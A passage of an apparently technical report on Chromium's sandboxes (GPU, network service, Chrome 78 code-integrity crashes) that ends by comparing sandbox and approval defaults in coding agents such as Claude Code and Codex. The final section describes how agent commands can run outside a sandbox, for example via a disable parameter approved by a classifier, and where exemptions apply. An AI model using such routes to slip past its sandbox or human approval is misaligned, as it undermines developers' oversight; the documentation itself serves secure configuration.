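| Second quarter of 2024 | Partly complete, but unlikely to be finished that year |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Work on the shader translator and support for more texture formats |
| Second quarter of 2025 | First working version of Aquarium, a WebGL demo, with nearly all tests passing |
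| Third quarter of 2025 | Approaching code completion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 and first quarter of 2026 | No mention |

Even once the code was complete, Chromium would still have to move ANGLE and release the new arrangement to users. Recent security fixes suggest that it had not done so everywhere by mid-2026. In August, Google (2026) fixed an ANGLE bug that let an attacker write outside the intended memory. It rated the bug critical, a rating Chromium normally reserves for bugs that give an attacker access beyond the renderer's sandbox. In September, Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) included fixes for at least four critical WebGL bugs.

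These numbers do not show that the graphics code has become worse. Chromium's developers reported in early 2026 that AI models were finding more security bugs, and they were looking for design changes that would make whole categories of bugs less harmful. The ANGLE project fits that aim because it would limit the damage from undiscovered ANGLE bugs.

Moving the code is easier to test before release than restricting the process around it. A stricter token takes little code, but its effects depend on each user's drivers and other software, which developers can't reproduce in full. Most of the work on ANGLE is making sure it still draws correctly, and developers can check much of that with a shared set of tests before any user receives the change. They called passing those tests the "key blocker" for the move. Drivers may still behave differently with the new commands, so a staged release would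 remain necessary.

Moving ANGLE also gives narrower protection than a stricter GPU sandbox, which would limit an attacker who exploited any bug in the process, including one in a driver that Chromium's developers cannot fix. The move helps only with bugs in ANGLE. The drivers and Dawn's server would stay in the GPU process, and Chromium would then rely on Dawn to check all WebGL commands. In July 2026 Google fixed a critical bug in Dawn that it described as insufficient validation of untrusted input.

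Chromium's developers are therefore also making the code safer where it runs. They have applied MiraclePtr, which makes use-after-free bugs harder to exploit, to Dawn, and have begun enforcing safer buffer handling in both Dawn and ANGLE. Even after ANGLE moves, the GPU process probably won't be able to use USER_RESTRICTED, because it will still contain the drivers.

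## Chromium's utility processes and the network service on Windows

Chromium's utility processes are easier to restrict than its GPU process because each hosts a single service, and developers can choose a sandbox to suit it. Most of these services now run in a sandbox on Windows. The most important exception is the network service. Chromium's developers began testing a sandbox for it in June 2019 and were still experimenting with one on Windows in early 2026.

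### How a service declares its sandbox

A Chromium service exchanges messages with other processes through a system called Mojo. The service's developers list the messages it accepts in an interface file, where they also set the `ServiceSandbox` attribute to a sandbox type, such as kAudio. When the browser process starts the service, it applies that type's restrictions for the user's operating system.

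Chromium 128's sandbox types include a few general ones, among them kUtility, kService and kServiceWithJit, which is for services that generate machine code as they run. Most of the others are for one kind of work, and some exist on only one operating system. Windows, for instance, has its own types for reading icons and converting PDF files. A service can also declare kNoSandbox, and one Windows type gives a service elevated privileges.

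A developer can tighten the kAudio sandbox type without changing the rules for printing. General types such as kService are riskier to change because a new rule affects every service that uses them. If one of those services fails under the new rule, developers can give it its own type and keep the restriction for the rest.

The services need very different levels of access, and the proxy resolver needs the least. It runs a small JavaScript program that some organisations distribute to pick a proxy server for each web address. It receives the program and the address in messages and returns the answer the same way, so it doesn't need to open files or devices itself. Chromium's Windows diagnostics from February 2020 show it running with the same token and integrity level as a renderer.

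The audio service has to open sound devices, which work through Windows and the manufacturers' drivers. In the same diagnostics, its token was looser than the GPU process's. But it had one mitigation that the proxy resolver lacked, so a service with a looser token does not have weaker protection in every respect.

Chromium divides printing between several services. The print compositor combines the parts of a page, which may come from different renderers, into one document. A separate service, the print backend, communicates with printers. This split lets the compositor process web content without access to printer drivers.

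| Service | What it has to reach | Windows restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy resolver | The program and the address it receives | Lockdown token, untrusted integrity |
| Audio | Sound devices and their drivers | Restricted Non Admin token, low integrity |
| Print compositor | Page content and fonts | Its own sandbox type, with an optional LPAC |
| Network service | The internet, cookies, the cache and the user's Windows sign-in | None in February 2020 |

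### The print compositor's optional container

Chromium's developers have written a stricter sandbox for the print compositor, but most users don't have it. In the source code from November 2025, a feature flag puts the compositor in an LPAC, the stricter kind of AppContainer. The flag is off by default, so an ordinary installation keeps the older sandbox unless Google turns it on remotely.

According to a comment beside the flag, an enterprise policy may override it and disable the container. Chromium has therefore given administrators a way to disable the restriction before most of their users receive it, which is the order its guidelines for companies recommend.

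The code contains no reason for leaving the flag off. One likely difficulty is that printing can fail without crashing any process, so Chrome's crash reports would not show the failure. If developers forgot to grant access to a folder of fonts, for example, a page could look right on the screen but print in the wrong font or with no text.

### What a network sandbox has to allow

The network service is harder to restrict than the compositor because it needs more access to the system and because no web page loads if it cannot start. It has to open connections, read and write the user's cookies, detect when a laptop changes networks, and sign in to company servers with the user's Windows account.

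On Windows, the planned sandbox is an AppContainer, which cannot open ordinary files in the user's profile. Chromium therefore has to copy the network service's data to a new directory and give the sandbox access to it. It marks success with a file named NetworkDataMigrated. Once that file exists, Chromium no longer treats the data in the old directory as valid. If Chrome stops partway through the migration, the file is missing, and the next start can still use the old data as the valid copy.

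Other operating systems are at different stages. On macOS the network service always has a sandbox, and the November 2025 code contains no flag to turn it off. On Linux the sandbox is off by default and has separate flags for its system call filter and its list of permitted files. If a developer turns off the filter's flag, Chromium installs a filter that allows every call, so the developer can find out which part of the sandbox is causing a fault without removing the rest.

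### Announced dates and actual defaults

*Enable Network Service Sandbox on the bots* (Harris, 2019) turned on the sandbox for Chromium's automated test machines. The sandbox then took years to come close to reaching ordinary users, and Google missed several dates it had announced.

| When | What happened on Windows |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Sandbox on for test machines |
| February 2020 | No sandbox in the released browser |
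| 2022 | Edge gets a policy to control the sandbox; the flag is off in Chromium 103 |
| Before Chrome 110 | Google tells companies the sandbox is coming |
| Early 2024 | Planned for Chrome 122 |
| June 2024 | Planned for Chrome 127 |
| July 2024 | Chrome 127 arrives, with the sandbox still listed as upcoming |
| Late 2024 | Planned for Chrome 132 |
| January 2025 | Listed as a current change in Chrome 132 |
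| August and October 2025 | Flag off in the source code |
| November 2025 | Flag on in the source code |
| 8 December 2025 | Flag off again |
| Early 2026 | Experiments continue |

Microsoft, which builds its Edge browser on Chromium, gave administrators an early way to opt out of the network service sandbox. Endicott's *Microsoft Edge Dev now lets you disable Network Service Sandbox* reports that the test version Edge Dev 102 added a policy for turning the sandbox on or off. Microsoft warned that disabling it increased the security risk. At least one Edge user still had to enable the sandbox by hand in 2024, so the warning may not mean that Edge already had it on. Chromium's own code for version 103 included the sandbox's flag but had it switched off.

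Google also began notifying companies during this period. Its release notes from before Chrome 110 came out list the sandbox among upcoming changes. By early 2024 the target was Chrome 122, according to a forum thread titled *Chrome strengthens security on Windows*.

Google's *Chrome 126 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2024) moved the launch of the network service sandbox to Chrome 127 and warned that the sandbox might stop third-party code from tampering with the service. This could affect programs that inject code into Chrome, such as data-loss-prevention software, which checks whether employees are sending confidential material out of the company. Google linked to testing instructions and a form for reporting faults, and named the policy that would turn the sandbox off, NetworkServiceSandboxEnabled.

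The notice set no end date for the policy that let administrators turn off the network sandbox. In the same document, Google announced that a policy for a new accessibility feature would stop working in Chrome 137, to give companies about a year to adapt. Without a similar deadline, administrators who turned off the network sandbox had less reason to press a software supplier for a fix.

Chrome 127 shipped without the change. Google's *Chrome 127 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2024) still listed it as upcoming, as did a later edition that year. The Chrome 131 notes repeated the warning almost word for word and scheduled the change for Chrome 132. This time it apparently shipped as scheduled, because the Chrome 132 notes listed "Network Service sandboxed on Windows" among the current changes.

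The source code does not match that entry. The sandbox is off by default in Debian's copy of Chromium 139, from August 2025, and in the October 2025 code that FreeBSD's developers modified. They turned it on by default for BSD systems and left it off for the others. The most likely explanation is that Google was turning the sandbox on remotely for some Chrome users, in which case the release notes could be accurate for those users despite the default in the code.

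Chromium's developers had also turned the sandbox on in their own builds by spring 2024. New versions of Chromium then stopped starting under Wine, a program that runs Windows software on Linux, and the developers had probably not planned for that setup. Maurer, in *New chromium versions don't start under wine anymore*, tested builds and traced the fault to one change, titled "Enable Network Service Sandbox on Windows". Wine did not have the Windows function that the new sandbox called to create AppContainers, and Wine's developers added support in version 9.10. By August 2025 the default was off, so either Chromium's developers withdrew the change or it had only ever applied to test builds.

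### Computers without the sandbox

Even with the flag on, Chromium excludes two groups of Windows computers. Its developers already knew of a fault affecting each group, so the browser checks for these machines before it starts the network service.

The first group is machines with ARM64 processors, which some newer Windows laptops use. The exclusion also applies when these machines run Intel or AMD builds of Chrome through emulation. It was added because Windows failed to launch the network service's LPAC on them. Chromium's developers removed the exclusion in July 2024, thinking they had fixed the problem, but some test machines still failed. *Reland "Temporarily disable network sandbox on arm64"* (Harris, 2024) restored it. In the November 2025 code, the exclusion is still described as temporary and the root cause of the failure as undiagnosed.

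By then, however, the network service's default had changed from an LPAC to an ordinary AppContainer, and a separate flag chose between the two. The launch failures on ARM64 might not occur with the looser container, but Chromium's developers kept the exclusion.

The second group has versions of Windows 10 older than 20H1, the update from the first half of 2020. These versions lack GetNetworkConnectivityHint, the Windows function Chromium uses inside the sandbox to detect changes to the network connection. Without it, the browser would start and load pages, but it would not detect that a laptop had moved from the office Wi-Fi to a phone's hotspot. Someone testing on a fixed connection would probably never see the fault.

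The developers planned to replace the function with one that works on older versions and also inside an LPAC. This suggests that the existing function fails in an LPAC, which would help explain why they chose the ordinary AppContainer. An option that stops the network service from loading libraries that Microsoft has not signed was also off. Google's attempt to apply a similar rule to renderers in Chrome 78 had crashed pages on machines with certain security software.

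### How Chrome decides at startup

The browser goes through several checks before it starts the network service. Chromium's code from November 2025 makes them in this order on Windows:

| Check | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Has a sandboxed launch failed in this major version? | No sandbox |
| Is the computer in an excluded group? | No sandbox |
| Has an administrator set the policy? | Follow the policy |
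| None of these | Follow the feature flag |

If a company sets the policy to on for all its laptops, the network service still runs without a sandbox on ARM64 laptops and on any other laptop where one launch has failed. The browser checks for both conditions before it reads the policy, so an administrator cannot use the policy to override them.

A launch counts as failed if Windows cannot start the process or if the process crashes before it can exchange messages with the browser. Chrome records the version number of the failure and starts the service without a sandbox until the next major version, when it tries the sandbox again. At the current release pace, the wait is about two weeks. If developers find a fix sooner, Google can remotely change a flag so that affected machines clear the recorded failure and retry.

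This fallback is sensible because these users would otherwise have a browser that loads nothing. However, Chrome can lose the protection without telling the user. For users who share such data, Chrome sends Google the error codes for failed launches so developers can count them.

On Linux and ChromeOS, but not on Windows, Chromium also checks for Kerberos, a system many organisations use to sign employees in to internal websites automatically with their computer login. Chromium relies on an outside library for Kerberos, and that library cannot run in the sandbox. Once a Linux user has received a request for this kind of sign-in, Chromium starts the network service without a sandbox. If the first request arrives while the service is already sandboxed, Chromium restarts it without the sandbox. The developers knew about this conflict and gave up the sandbox for users who needed the feature.

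### What stopped working

The fallback can catch only a failure to start, but in the faults Windows users reported, the service started normally and something else stopped working.

The clearest case involves AdGuard, an ad blocker that filters traffic for the whole computer. One of its Windows drivers uses TDI, an old network interface that Microsoft no longer supports. Windows sends traffic from programs in an AppContainer through a newer interface, which that driver cannot intercept. AdGuard's *Filtering issues in Chrome 142+ when using the TDI driver* explains that all the browser's traffic then goes unfiltered. Pages still load, and Chrome itself works normally.

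AdGuard wrote that Chrome 142 launches the network service in an AppContainer "by default", but also that Google's experiments control the behaviour. The second statement fits the October 2025 source code better. If experiments do control it, two people with the same versions of Chrome and AdGuard could get different results, which makes such faults confusing to report.

AdGuard's lasting fix was a new driver that was still experimental. For people who could not wait, it published registry files that set Chrome's policies to turn the sandbox off. It warned that these files reduce security, affect every user of the computer, and should not be deployed across an organisation. The files also turn off the AppContainer for renderers. AdGuard attributed the fault only to the network service, so users who apply the files may lose a second protection without any benefit. The settings remain after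 the new driver is installed, until someone removes them.

According to *Fix user-scoped Windows Firewall rules after a recent Chrome update*, the sandbox also breaks firewall rules that apply to one user's connections, because the sandboxed network service has a restricted token that makes it harder to filter connections by user. The suggested fix is again to turn the sandbox off by policy. The page links to the notice for Chrome 132, which is further evidence that the sandbox had reached some users long before it became the default in the code.

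Google had warned companies about programs that inject code into Chrome. AdGuard's driver and the firewall rules work outside the browser, so an administrator who followed the warning and tested only programs that inject code would have missed them. Both control network traffic, so if they fail without the user noticing, the user may lose a protection they believe is still working.

The evidence of trouble with stored data is weaker. In the thread on Chrome 122, an Edge user wrote that enabling the sandbox logged them out of every website, as if the browser were blocking cookies, and that disabling it logged them back in. The cookies must have survived, so the sandboxed service probably could not read them. A mistake in moving the data or in granting access to the new directory would have this effect. But this was one person with an unusual interest in security settings, and other changes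 to the same computer could have contributed.

The network sandbox may also have broken enterprise sign-in. In *Chrome 143*, Aronovich (2025) reported on 4 December that Kerberos sign-in to a local server had stopped working after an update. The application had worked for years and still worked in Edge. A Chromium developer first asked whether a certificate was failing, and Aronovich said it was not. The developer then suspected a new permission for local network access, but the policy for that permission did not help. Nobody in the discussion suggested turning off the network sandbox, which would have been a quick way to test whether it was the cause. The cause was still unknown when Aronovich filed a bug report the next day.

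None of these reports involves a certificate error. Chromium has a separate service interface for certificate checks, so restricting the network service may affect them less than cookies or sign-in.

### The revert of December 2025

In November 2025 Chromium's developers turned the network sandbox on by default in the Windows code, "in preparation for the full launch". They turned it off again on 8 December. *Revert "Enable network sandbox by default on Windows"* (Harris, 2025) gives only a bug number as the reason, so the public record of the change does not explain what went wrong.

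The Kerberos fault is a plausible explanation for the revert. Aronovich reported it four days earlier, and the developers already knew that the sandbox and Kerberos conflicted on Linux. Broken sign-in can also lock a company's employees out of their internal websites, which would be serious enough to stop a launch.

The case has gaps, though. Harris cited a different bug from the one Aronovich filed. Its number is slightly lower, so someone probably filed it a little earlier, and it may or may not concern the same fault. The sandbox was also still off by default in late October, and new code normally took weeks to reach Stable, so the November change probably came too late for Chrome 143. If the sandbox did break Aronovich's sign-in, a remote experiment must have turned it on, and Google could have ended that experiment without changing the code.

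Work on the project continued after the revert. Chromium's report for the last quarter of 2025 did not mention it, but Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team had "continued experimenting with network service sandboxing on Windows". As of July 2026, Chromium's collected security reports contained no announcement of a full launch, so in late 2026 the sandbox probably still protects only some Windows users.

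### What the delay costs

An attacker who takes over a renderer can do little to the rest of the computer, but the renderer has to send messages to the network service to load anything. If those messages can trigger a memory bug in the network service, the attacker may be able to run code there. If the network service isn't sandboxed, that code has the user's full rights, so two bugs are enough to get from a web page to the user's account.

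Such bugs still occur. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-8530* describes one in Chrome's network code on Windows, fixed in version 148. Chrome could use memory after releasing it, which could potentially let an attacker who already controlled a renderer escape the sandbox. Chromium rated the bug's severity as high. The advisory does not distinguish between users who had the network sandbox and users who did not.

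The network service sandbox protects the user's computer much better than their online accounts. An attacker who took over the sandboxed service would be confined to an AppContainer, and would normally need another bug, in Windows or in the browser process, to reach the user's documents. But they would control a process that holds the user's cookies and handles their traffic, and stolen cookies can be enough to get into someone's email.

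The faults that delayed the sandbox also caused users real problems, and those are easier to see. Someone who can't sign in at work complains the same morning, but someone attacked through an unsandboxed network service may never learn how it happened, and most users never face such an attack. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to whether a delay is worthwhile, because nearly all of them come from people affected by the faults.

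### When a restriction counts as deployed

Between Chrome 132 and the revert, it was hard to say whether Chrome had a network sandbox on Windows. According to the release notes it did, but the sandbox was off in the source code for most of the period, and users of the same version could have different settings. Chromium's table of unsandboxed processes uses a stricter test. It tracks the Stable channel's default configuration and counts a restriction only once 100% of users on that configuration have it, so it still classed the network service on Windows as unsandboxed in July 2026. But the table's contents date from version 128, so this alone is weak evidence about later versions.

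Chromium does not give a reason for the 100% rule, but it may be that the table is used to rate security bugs. If 95% of Windows users had the network sandbox, a bug in the network service would do limited damage on their computers, and a rating based on them would be lower. The other 5%, still millions of people, would face the full damage, and the lower rating might delay the fix.

A partial rollout is also easy to undo. Google can end an experiment remotely, and a single revert removed the default in December 2025. If Chromium had lowered its ratings when the experiment began, it would have had to raise them again, including for bugs developers had already put off.

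The rule is workable because it refers to the default configuration, which lets Chromium ignore choices that individual users and companies make. Without that reference, the rule would be almost impossible to meet, since some administrators will always turn the sandbox off and the fallback will always leave a few machines without it. The ARM64 laptops remain a problem because they have no sandbox by default. Chromium could give them a separate entry, just as it lists ChromeOS separately from other versions of Linux for the GPU process. Otherwise one undiagnosed launch failure would keep the network service on the unsandboxed list for all of Windows.

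## Chrome 78 and the security software it broke

A restriction that Google added to the renderer in October 2019 made every page crash as soon as it opened on some Windows computers. This was much more visible than most of the faults in Chromium's network sandbox, which left pages loading normally. Google turned the restriction off for everyone within days and brought it back in December.

### Why a refused library crashes every page

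Chromium calls this restriction "renderer code integrity." Windows checks the digital signature of each library a renderer tries to load and refuses any that Microsoft has not signed. Microsoft does not sign Chrome's own libraries, so Chromium's sandbox code exempts them. The check relies on a Windows 10 feature called Code Integrity Guard and does not work on older versions of Windows.

Browser makers had long wanted other companies' code out of the processes that run web pages, because it is a leading cause of crashes and slowness. Many security products inject a library into each program as it starts, so that they can watch the program from inside. text/plain, a blog on browser engineering, explained in September 2019 why such a product could make Chrome unusable:

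1. The user opens a tab, and the browser process starts a renderer with the check turned on.
2. The security product tries to load its library into the renderer.
3. Windows finds that Microsoft has not signed the library and refuses to load it.
4. The renderer crashes, and the browser process shows Chrome's "Aw, Snap!" error page in the tab.
5. The user reloads the page, Chrome starts another renderer, and the security product tries again.

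A program can often keep running when Windows refuses to load a library, but these products probably insert theirs so early that Windows treats the refusal as a failure of the whole process.

Microsoft had used the same protection in its original Edge browser since 2015. Edge was then a few months old, so few products could have depended on injecting code into it. Chrome was eleven years old by 2019, so Edge was probably a poor guide to what would break in Chrome.

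### Warnings, release and withdrawal

The first warning came from Chrome's Canary channel. *Chrome Canary crashes on Windows 10 with ‘Aw, snap’ error* (Parmar, 2019) reported on 5 August that version 78.0.3874.0 crashed on every page, including the settings and the page that checks for updates. Starting the browser with renderer code integrity turned off stopped the crashes. According to Neowin's *Latest Chrome Canary build crashes with ‘Aw, snap' error*, Google soon fixed the build, but users had to download the new one manually. Engineers from Google and Microsoft suspected a conflict with another program's library and asked users which libraries their browsers had loaded.

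The crashes continued after the fix for a small number of users on version 78.0.3875.0 and later, according to text/plain. It named older versions of Symantec Endpoint Protection, a security product for companies, as a known cause.

Chrome 78 reached the Stable channel in late October with the check turned on. As crash reports increased, a Google support manager told companies to update Symantec's product to version 14.2 or later, or to turn off the check with an enterprise policy. But Chrome Unboxed reported that a growing number of personal computers were crashing too, for reasons Google did not yet know. Google asked the computers' owners to send feedback and say which antivirus software they had.

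Softpedia reported that Google then named three more products that were probably involved: PC Matic, Print Audit and Palo Alto Traps. Google turned the check off for everyone while it worked with the suppliers. Brangers (2019) wrote on 29 October, in *Developers temporarily disable feature causing “Aw, Snap!” crashes in Chrome 78*, that Google had done this from its servers, so users only had to restart the browser.

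Broadcom's *CB Defense* describes the same conflict with a Carbon Black security product that was missing from Google's list. Broadcom now owns both that product and Symantec's.

| Product | Affected versions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec Endpoint Protection | 14.2 RU2 and earlier | Update to 14.2 RU2 MP1 |
| The same, with its Application Control feature, on Windows Server 2016 or the 2016 version of Windows 10 | All | Exempt Chrome in Symantec's settings, or turn off the check |
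| CB Defense | Sensor 3.4.0.1052 and earlier | Update to 3.4.0.1070 |
| PC Matic, Print Audit, Palo Alto Traps | Not specified by Google | Ask the supplier |

The Symantec entries come from Broadcom's *Google Chrome/Microsoft Edge Chromium version 78.0.x or later, error "Aw, Snap!"* and conflict with Google's first advice. A company that followed that advice by updating to an early release of 14.2 could still have had the fault. Broadcom's account is probably more reliable, since it concerns Broadcom's own product and names the exact build that fixed the fault.

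### The return in Chrome 79

Google's *Q4 2019 Summary from Chrome Security* records that Chrome 79 enabled the check on supported versions of Windows. Google released Chrome 79 to the Stable channel on 10 December 2019 and expected it to reach users over the following days or weeks. The original target was mid-November, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Chrome 78 Disables Code Integrity Check to Mitigate “Aw Snap!” Crashes*. That page summarises another outlet's report, so the target date is less certain than the release date.

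Google had said the pause would give suppliers time to update their software. It apparently announced no threshold for ending the pause, such as an acceptable crash rate or a list of products that had to be fixed first. Once the check returned, companies could still turn it off by policy.

The pause lasted about six weeks, long enough for a supplier to write a fix but not necessarily for every customer to install it. Two readers of the text/plain blog believed their Symantec software was up to date, but both had old versions of its library, including one built in November 2017. One of the readers had just run Symantec's updater, which mostly fetches new virus definitions and does not always update the program itself.

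Chromium made the fault easier to recognise from version 81 by showing the code STATUS_INVALID_IMAGE_HASH on the crash page, which distinguishes a refused library from other causes such as faulty memory. Windows also records the refused file's name in its event log, but few users would think to look there.

### Four years of a temporary opt-out

From Chrome 78, administrators could turn off the check with the RendererCodeIntegrityEnabled policy and restore a working browser without waiting for Google or the security supplier. Microsoft added a matching policy to Edge but warned in *Enable renderer code integrity (obsolete)* that turning off the check would let "unknown and potentially hostile code" into the renderer.

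Each browser had its own setting for turning off the check. A reader of the blog text/plain had a work computer on which Chrome ran normally but Edge crashed because of a library that seemed to belong to employee-monitoring software. The blog's author suspected that the company had turned off the check for Chrome and forgotten Edge.

Broadcom told customers of both its products how to turn off the check through the Windows registry. Like the settings in AdGuard's registry files, these remain after the fault is fixed, so some computers probably went without the check long after they needed to.

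By Chrome 114, in 2023, Google was listing the policy's removal as an upcoming change. In the *Chrome 116 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2023), published that August, Google scheduled the removal for Chrome 117 at the earliest and advised administrators to stop using the policy before then. A company that followed this advice would find any remaining conflict while it could still turn the check back off.

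Microsoft's policy last worked in Edge 118. Chrome and Edge share most of their code and use the same version numbers, so Chrome probably dropped its policy at about the same time, in autumn 2023. The opt-out therefore lasted about four years, although Chromium's current guidelines limit temporary policies to a year.

### The programme to block injected libraries

Google had been working since 2017 to keep injected code out of Chrome's browser process, where it runs with the user's full rights. Hamilton (2017) wrote in *Reducing Chrome crashes caused by third-party software* that about two-thirds of Chrome users on Windows had other software that interacted with the browser. Users with injected code were 15% more likely to experience crashes. Injection may not have caused the whole difference, because computers with a lot of added software may be less stable anyway.

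Hamilton announced three phases. Chrome 66 would warn users after a crash if other software had injected code. Chrome 69 would block the code, but if that stopped the browser from starting, Chrome would restart, allow the code and show a warning. Chrome 72 would remove this fallback. The fallback kept the browser usable but also let in the software that Google wanted to block, which may be why Google planned to keep it for only four months.

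Google announced in its *Chrome Enterprise Release Notes* for version 69 that Chrome now blocked injected code by default, and introduced the ThirdPartyBlockingEnabled policy to allow such code temporarily. The following month, Chan (2018) announced a more gradual approach in *Chrome Insider* after companies asked for more time. According to Tech Monitor, Chrome 70 would block the code only on computers that no organisation managed, and Chrome 71 would extend the block to managed computers.

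| | Blocking in the browser process | Renderer code integrity |
|---|---|---|
| First public notice | Ten months before blocking was due | Test builds by August 2019, about eleven weeks before release |
| Code allowed | Signed by Microsoft or Google, plus some exceptions | Signed by Microsoft, plus Chrome's own |
| If blocking stopped the browser from working | Chrome restarted and allowed the code, at first | Every page kept crashing |
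| Managed computers | Due one version later than others | Same release as others, with an opt-out |
| Opt-out policy | 2018 to 2025 | 2019 to about autumn 2023 |

The browser process needed exceptions because it still did work that depended on other companies' libraries. The Chromium Projects' *Third Party Developers* lists accessibility software, text-input tools, printer software and antivirus scanners that check downloads. Developers planned to move printing and download scanning into utility processes, where injection would do less harm. Renderers do none of this work directly, so Chromium could apply a stricter rule to them.

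Google promised to keep the blocking programme's opt-out policy through 2019 and to give six months' notice, then equal to four Chrome versions, before removing it. The policy remained available for much longer. Google's *Chrome 135 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2025) list it as deprecated in Chrome 132 and removed in Chrome 135, less than three months later, because of "unexpected issues". Google did not explain the issues. It may have announced the removal before Chrome 132, so the short gap does not prove it broke its promise.

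The programme also gave security suppliers nearly two years' warning that Google did not want their libraries inside Chrome. Several were still injecting them into renderers in October 2019. The opt-out policy may have reduced the pressure on suppliers, and companies that used the policy were probably among the most exposed when Chrome 78 arrived.

### Why testing missed much of the problem

Google knew about the Symantec conflict before the release and had an opt-out ready. Testing did not show how many other products were incompatible or how many users would be unable to load any page.

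One likely reason is that managed computers were rare in the test channels. Symantec Endpoint Protection, Palo Alto Traps and CB Defense are mainly for companies, whose employees often cannot install a test version of a browser on a work computer. People who choose Canary or Dev are more likely to be developers and enthusiasts. This is an inference, because Google has not published a breakdown of the security software its testers use.

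Old software explains less of the breakage. The two text/plain readers had outdated libraries, but Symantec's fault also affected 14.2 RU2, apparently the last version before the fix. A test on a well-maintained company computer could therefore have found the fault. The affected computers were not all in offices, since PC Matic also sells its antivirus software to home users.

Even a representative group of testers could have made the problem look small. Suppose that one Windows computer in 2,000 has an incompatible product. Among a million Beta users, 500 would be unable to open a page, and some would go back to Stable without reporting it. Among 200 million Stable users, 100,000 would have the same fault. If incompatible products were ten times rarer among Beta users, only 50 testers would see it.

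Chrome's automatic crash reports may have been little help, because a renderer that fails while Windows is still loading its libraries may not be able to record the cause. Google asked users to name their antivirus products, which suggests that it had not identified them from its own data. In the same quarter, Chromium's developers tried putting renderers in an AppContainer and again saw crashes that they thought third-party software had caused. In response, they improved error reporting before further experiments.

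The August fault was obvious and Google fixed it quickly, which may also have falsely reassured developers that the remaining reports were just a few leftover cases. Another warning came from Edge, where Microsoft had reportedly turned off the check a few weeks before Google did, according to Brangers. That would put Microsoft's decision at around the time of Chrome 78's release or earlier.

Google could have found the other products with less disruption by running a remote experiment that counted failed renderers among a small share of Stable users. Those users would have included managed computers in roughly their normal proportion. In the example above, a trial on 1% of Stable would have broken about 1,000 browsers, enough to reveal a pattern.

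## The sandbox defaults of coding agents

A developer gives a command-line coding agent a task in a terminal. The model then outputs a shell command or a file edit, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats. Without restrictions, these commands run with the developer's full permissions, so a mistaken or malicious one could delete files outside the project or send the developer's SSH keys to a stranger.

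Coding agents limit the danger with a sandbox, which restricts what a command can do once it runs, and with approval rules, which determine whether it runs. The approver can be the developer, who answers a permission prompt, or a second model.

### Defaults in four products

Anthropic makes Claude Code, OpenAI makes Codex, and Google makes Gemini CLI. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. The Claude Code column below follows Anthropic's *Settings reference* as of late November 2026. The other columns follow OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* and Cursor's *Terminal*, which date from May to August 2026, so those products may have changed since.

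| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | No, for the whole program | Yes |
| What commands can read | Nearly everything, including credential files | Files, with optional limits | Nearly everything (macOS) | Nearly everything |
| Where they can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders, but not .git | Project folder (macOS) | Project and temporary folders |
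| Network | No host approved in advance | Off | Open (macOS) | Off, or common development sites only |
| If the sandbox cannot start | Commands run without it | Commands can fail until the user turns it off | No fallback described | Cursor asks before running commands |
| If it blocks a command | The model can retry outside it, with approval | Codex asks to run the command outside it | Gemini CLI asks for extra permissions for that run | The user skips the command, runs it outside or exempts it for good |

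For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the rows on access describe the sandbox after a user has turned it on.

These sandboxes leave most of the disk readable. Firefox's content processes lost that access in 2017, but an agent's commands need compilers, libraries and settings from all over the system, so a short list of permitted folders would be hard to write. This makes the network restriction very important, because a command that has read a secret key can do little with it without a network connection. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile leaves both reading and the network open, so it mainly protects files outside the project from changes.

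By default, Codex recommends write access in folders under version control and read-only access elsewhere, presumably because version control lets the developer undo bad edits.

Gemini CLI also has a second, narrower sandbox around individual tools. Google explains how to turn it off, which suggests that it is on by default, but does not state the default. Cursor's documentation is inconsistent about network access. One table lists access as blocked by default, but the default network mode permits a built-in list of sites, including npm, PyPI and GitHub. Whether an ordinary package installation works depends on which is correct.

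Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The model's file-editing tools, hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session) and MCP servers (programs that give the model extra tools) run outside it. Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox alone insufficient for unattended work, and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program.

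### When Claude Code's sandbox fails or blocks a command

Claude Code has a classifier instead of a sandbox. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions on every plan start in what Anthropic's *Permission modes* calls auto mode. The classifier, a second model, reviews most commands before they run and blocks those that look destructive, send data to unfamiliar places or go beyond the user's request. It doesn't limit what a command can do once approved.

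On Linux, a developer who turns on Claude Code's sandbox may still run without it, because it depends on two other programs, bubblewrap and socat. If either is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and then runs commands unsandboxed, according to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a third-party guide to the settings. The usual approval rules still apply to those commands, even if the developer overlooks the warning.

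The setting `failIfUnavailable` turns the warning into an error, so Claude Code exits if its startup check finds that the sandbox cannot run. If the sandbox passes that check but then fails to initialise, the session continues, but Claude Code blocks every command that needs the sandbox. Anthropic offers the setting mainly for organisations that require sandboxing.

When a working sandbox blocks a command, Claude can retry it outside the sandbox with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. In Manual mode, which asks the user before most actions, the user normally approves the retry. In auto mode the classifier normally does, so a command can run outside the sandbox without any person agreeing to it. If the developer sets `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, Claude Code ignores the parameter. Anthropic calls this strict sandbox mode.

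In strict mode, a command can run outside the sandbox only if it is exempted in a list named `excludedCommands`. An entry such as `docker *` exempts Docker commands, though they still need the usual approval. The exemption applies only if the list covers every command in the call, so `docker *` alone does not exempt `npm ci && docker build .`. `cd build && docker compose up` stays in the sandbox even if the developer adds an entry for `cd`, as does any Docker command that saves its output to a file. A developer can therefore add an exemption and see the same failure again. Anthropic describes the list as a convenience rather than a security boundary, and recommends making a folder writable instead if that is all the tool needs.

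Companies can impose strict mode through managed settings, which override a developer's own. Claude Code then ignores exemptions that come with a project, so a downloaded project cannot use them to run commands outside the sandbox. It still applies exemptions from the developer's personal settings, and companies have no setting to prevent this.

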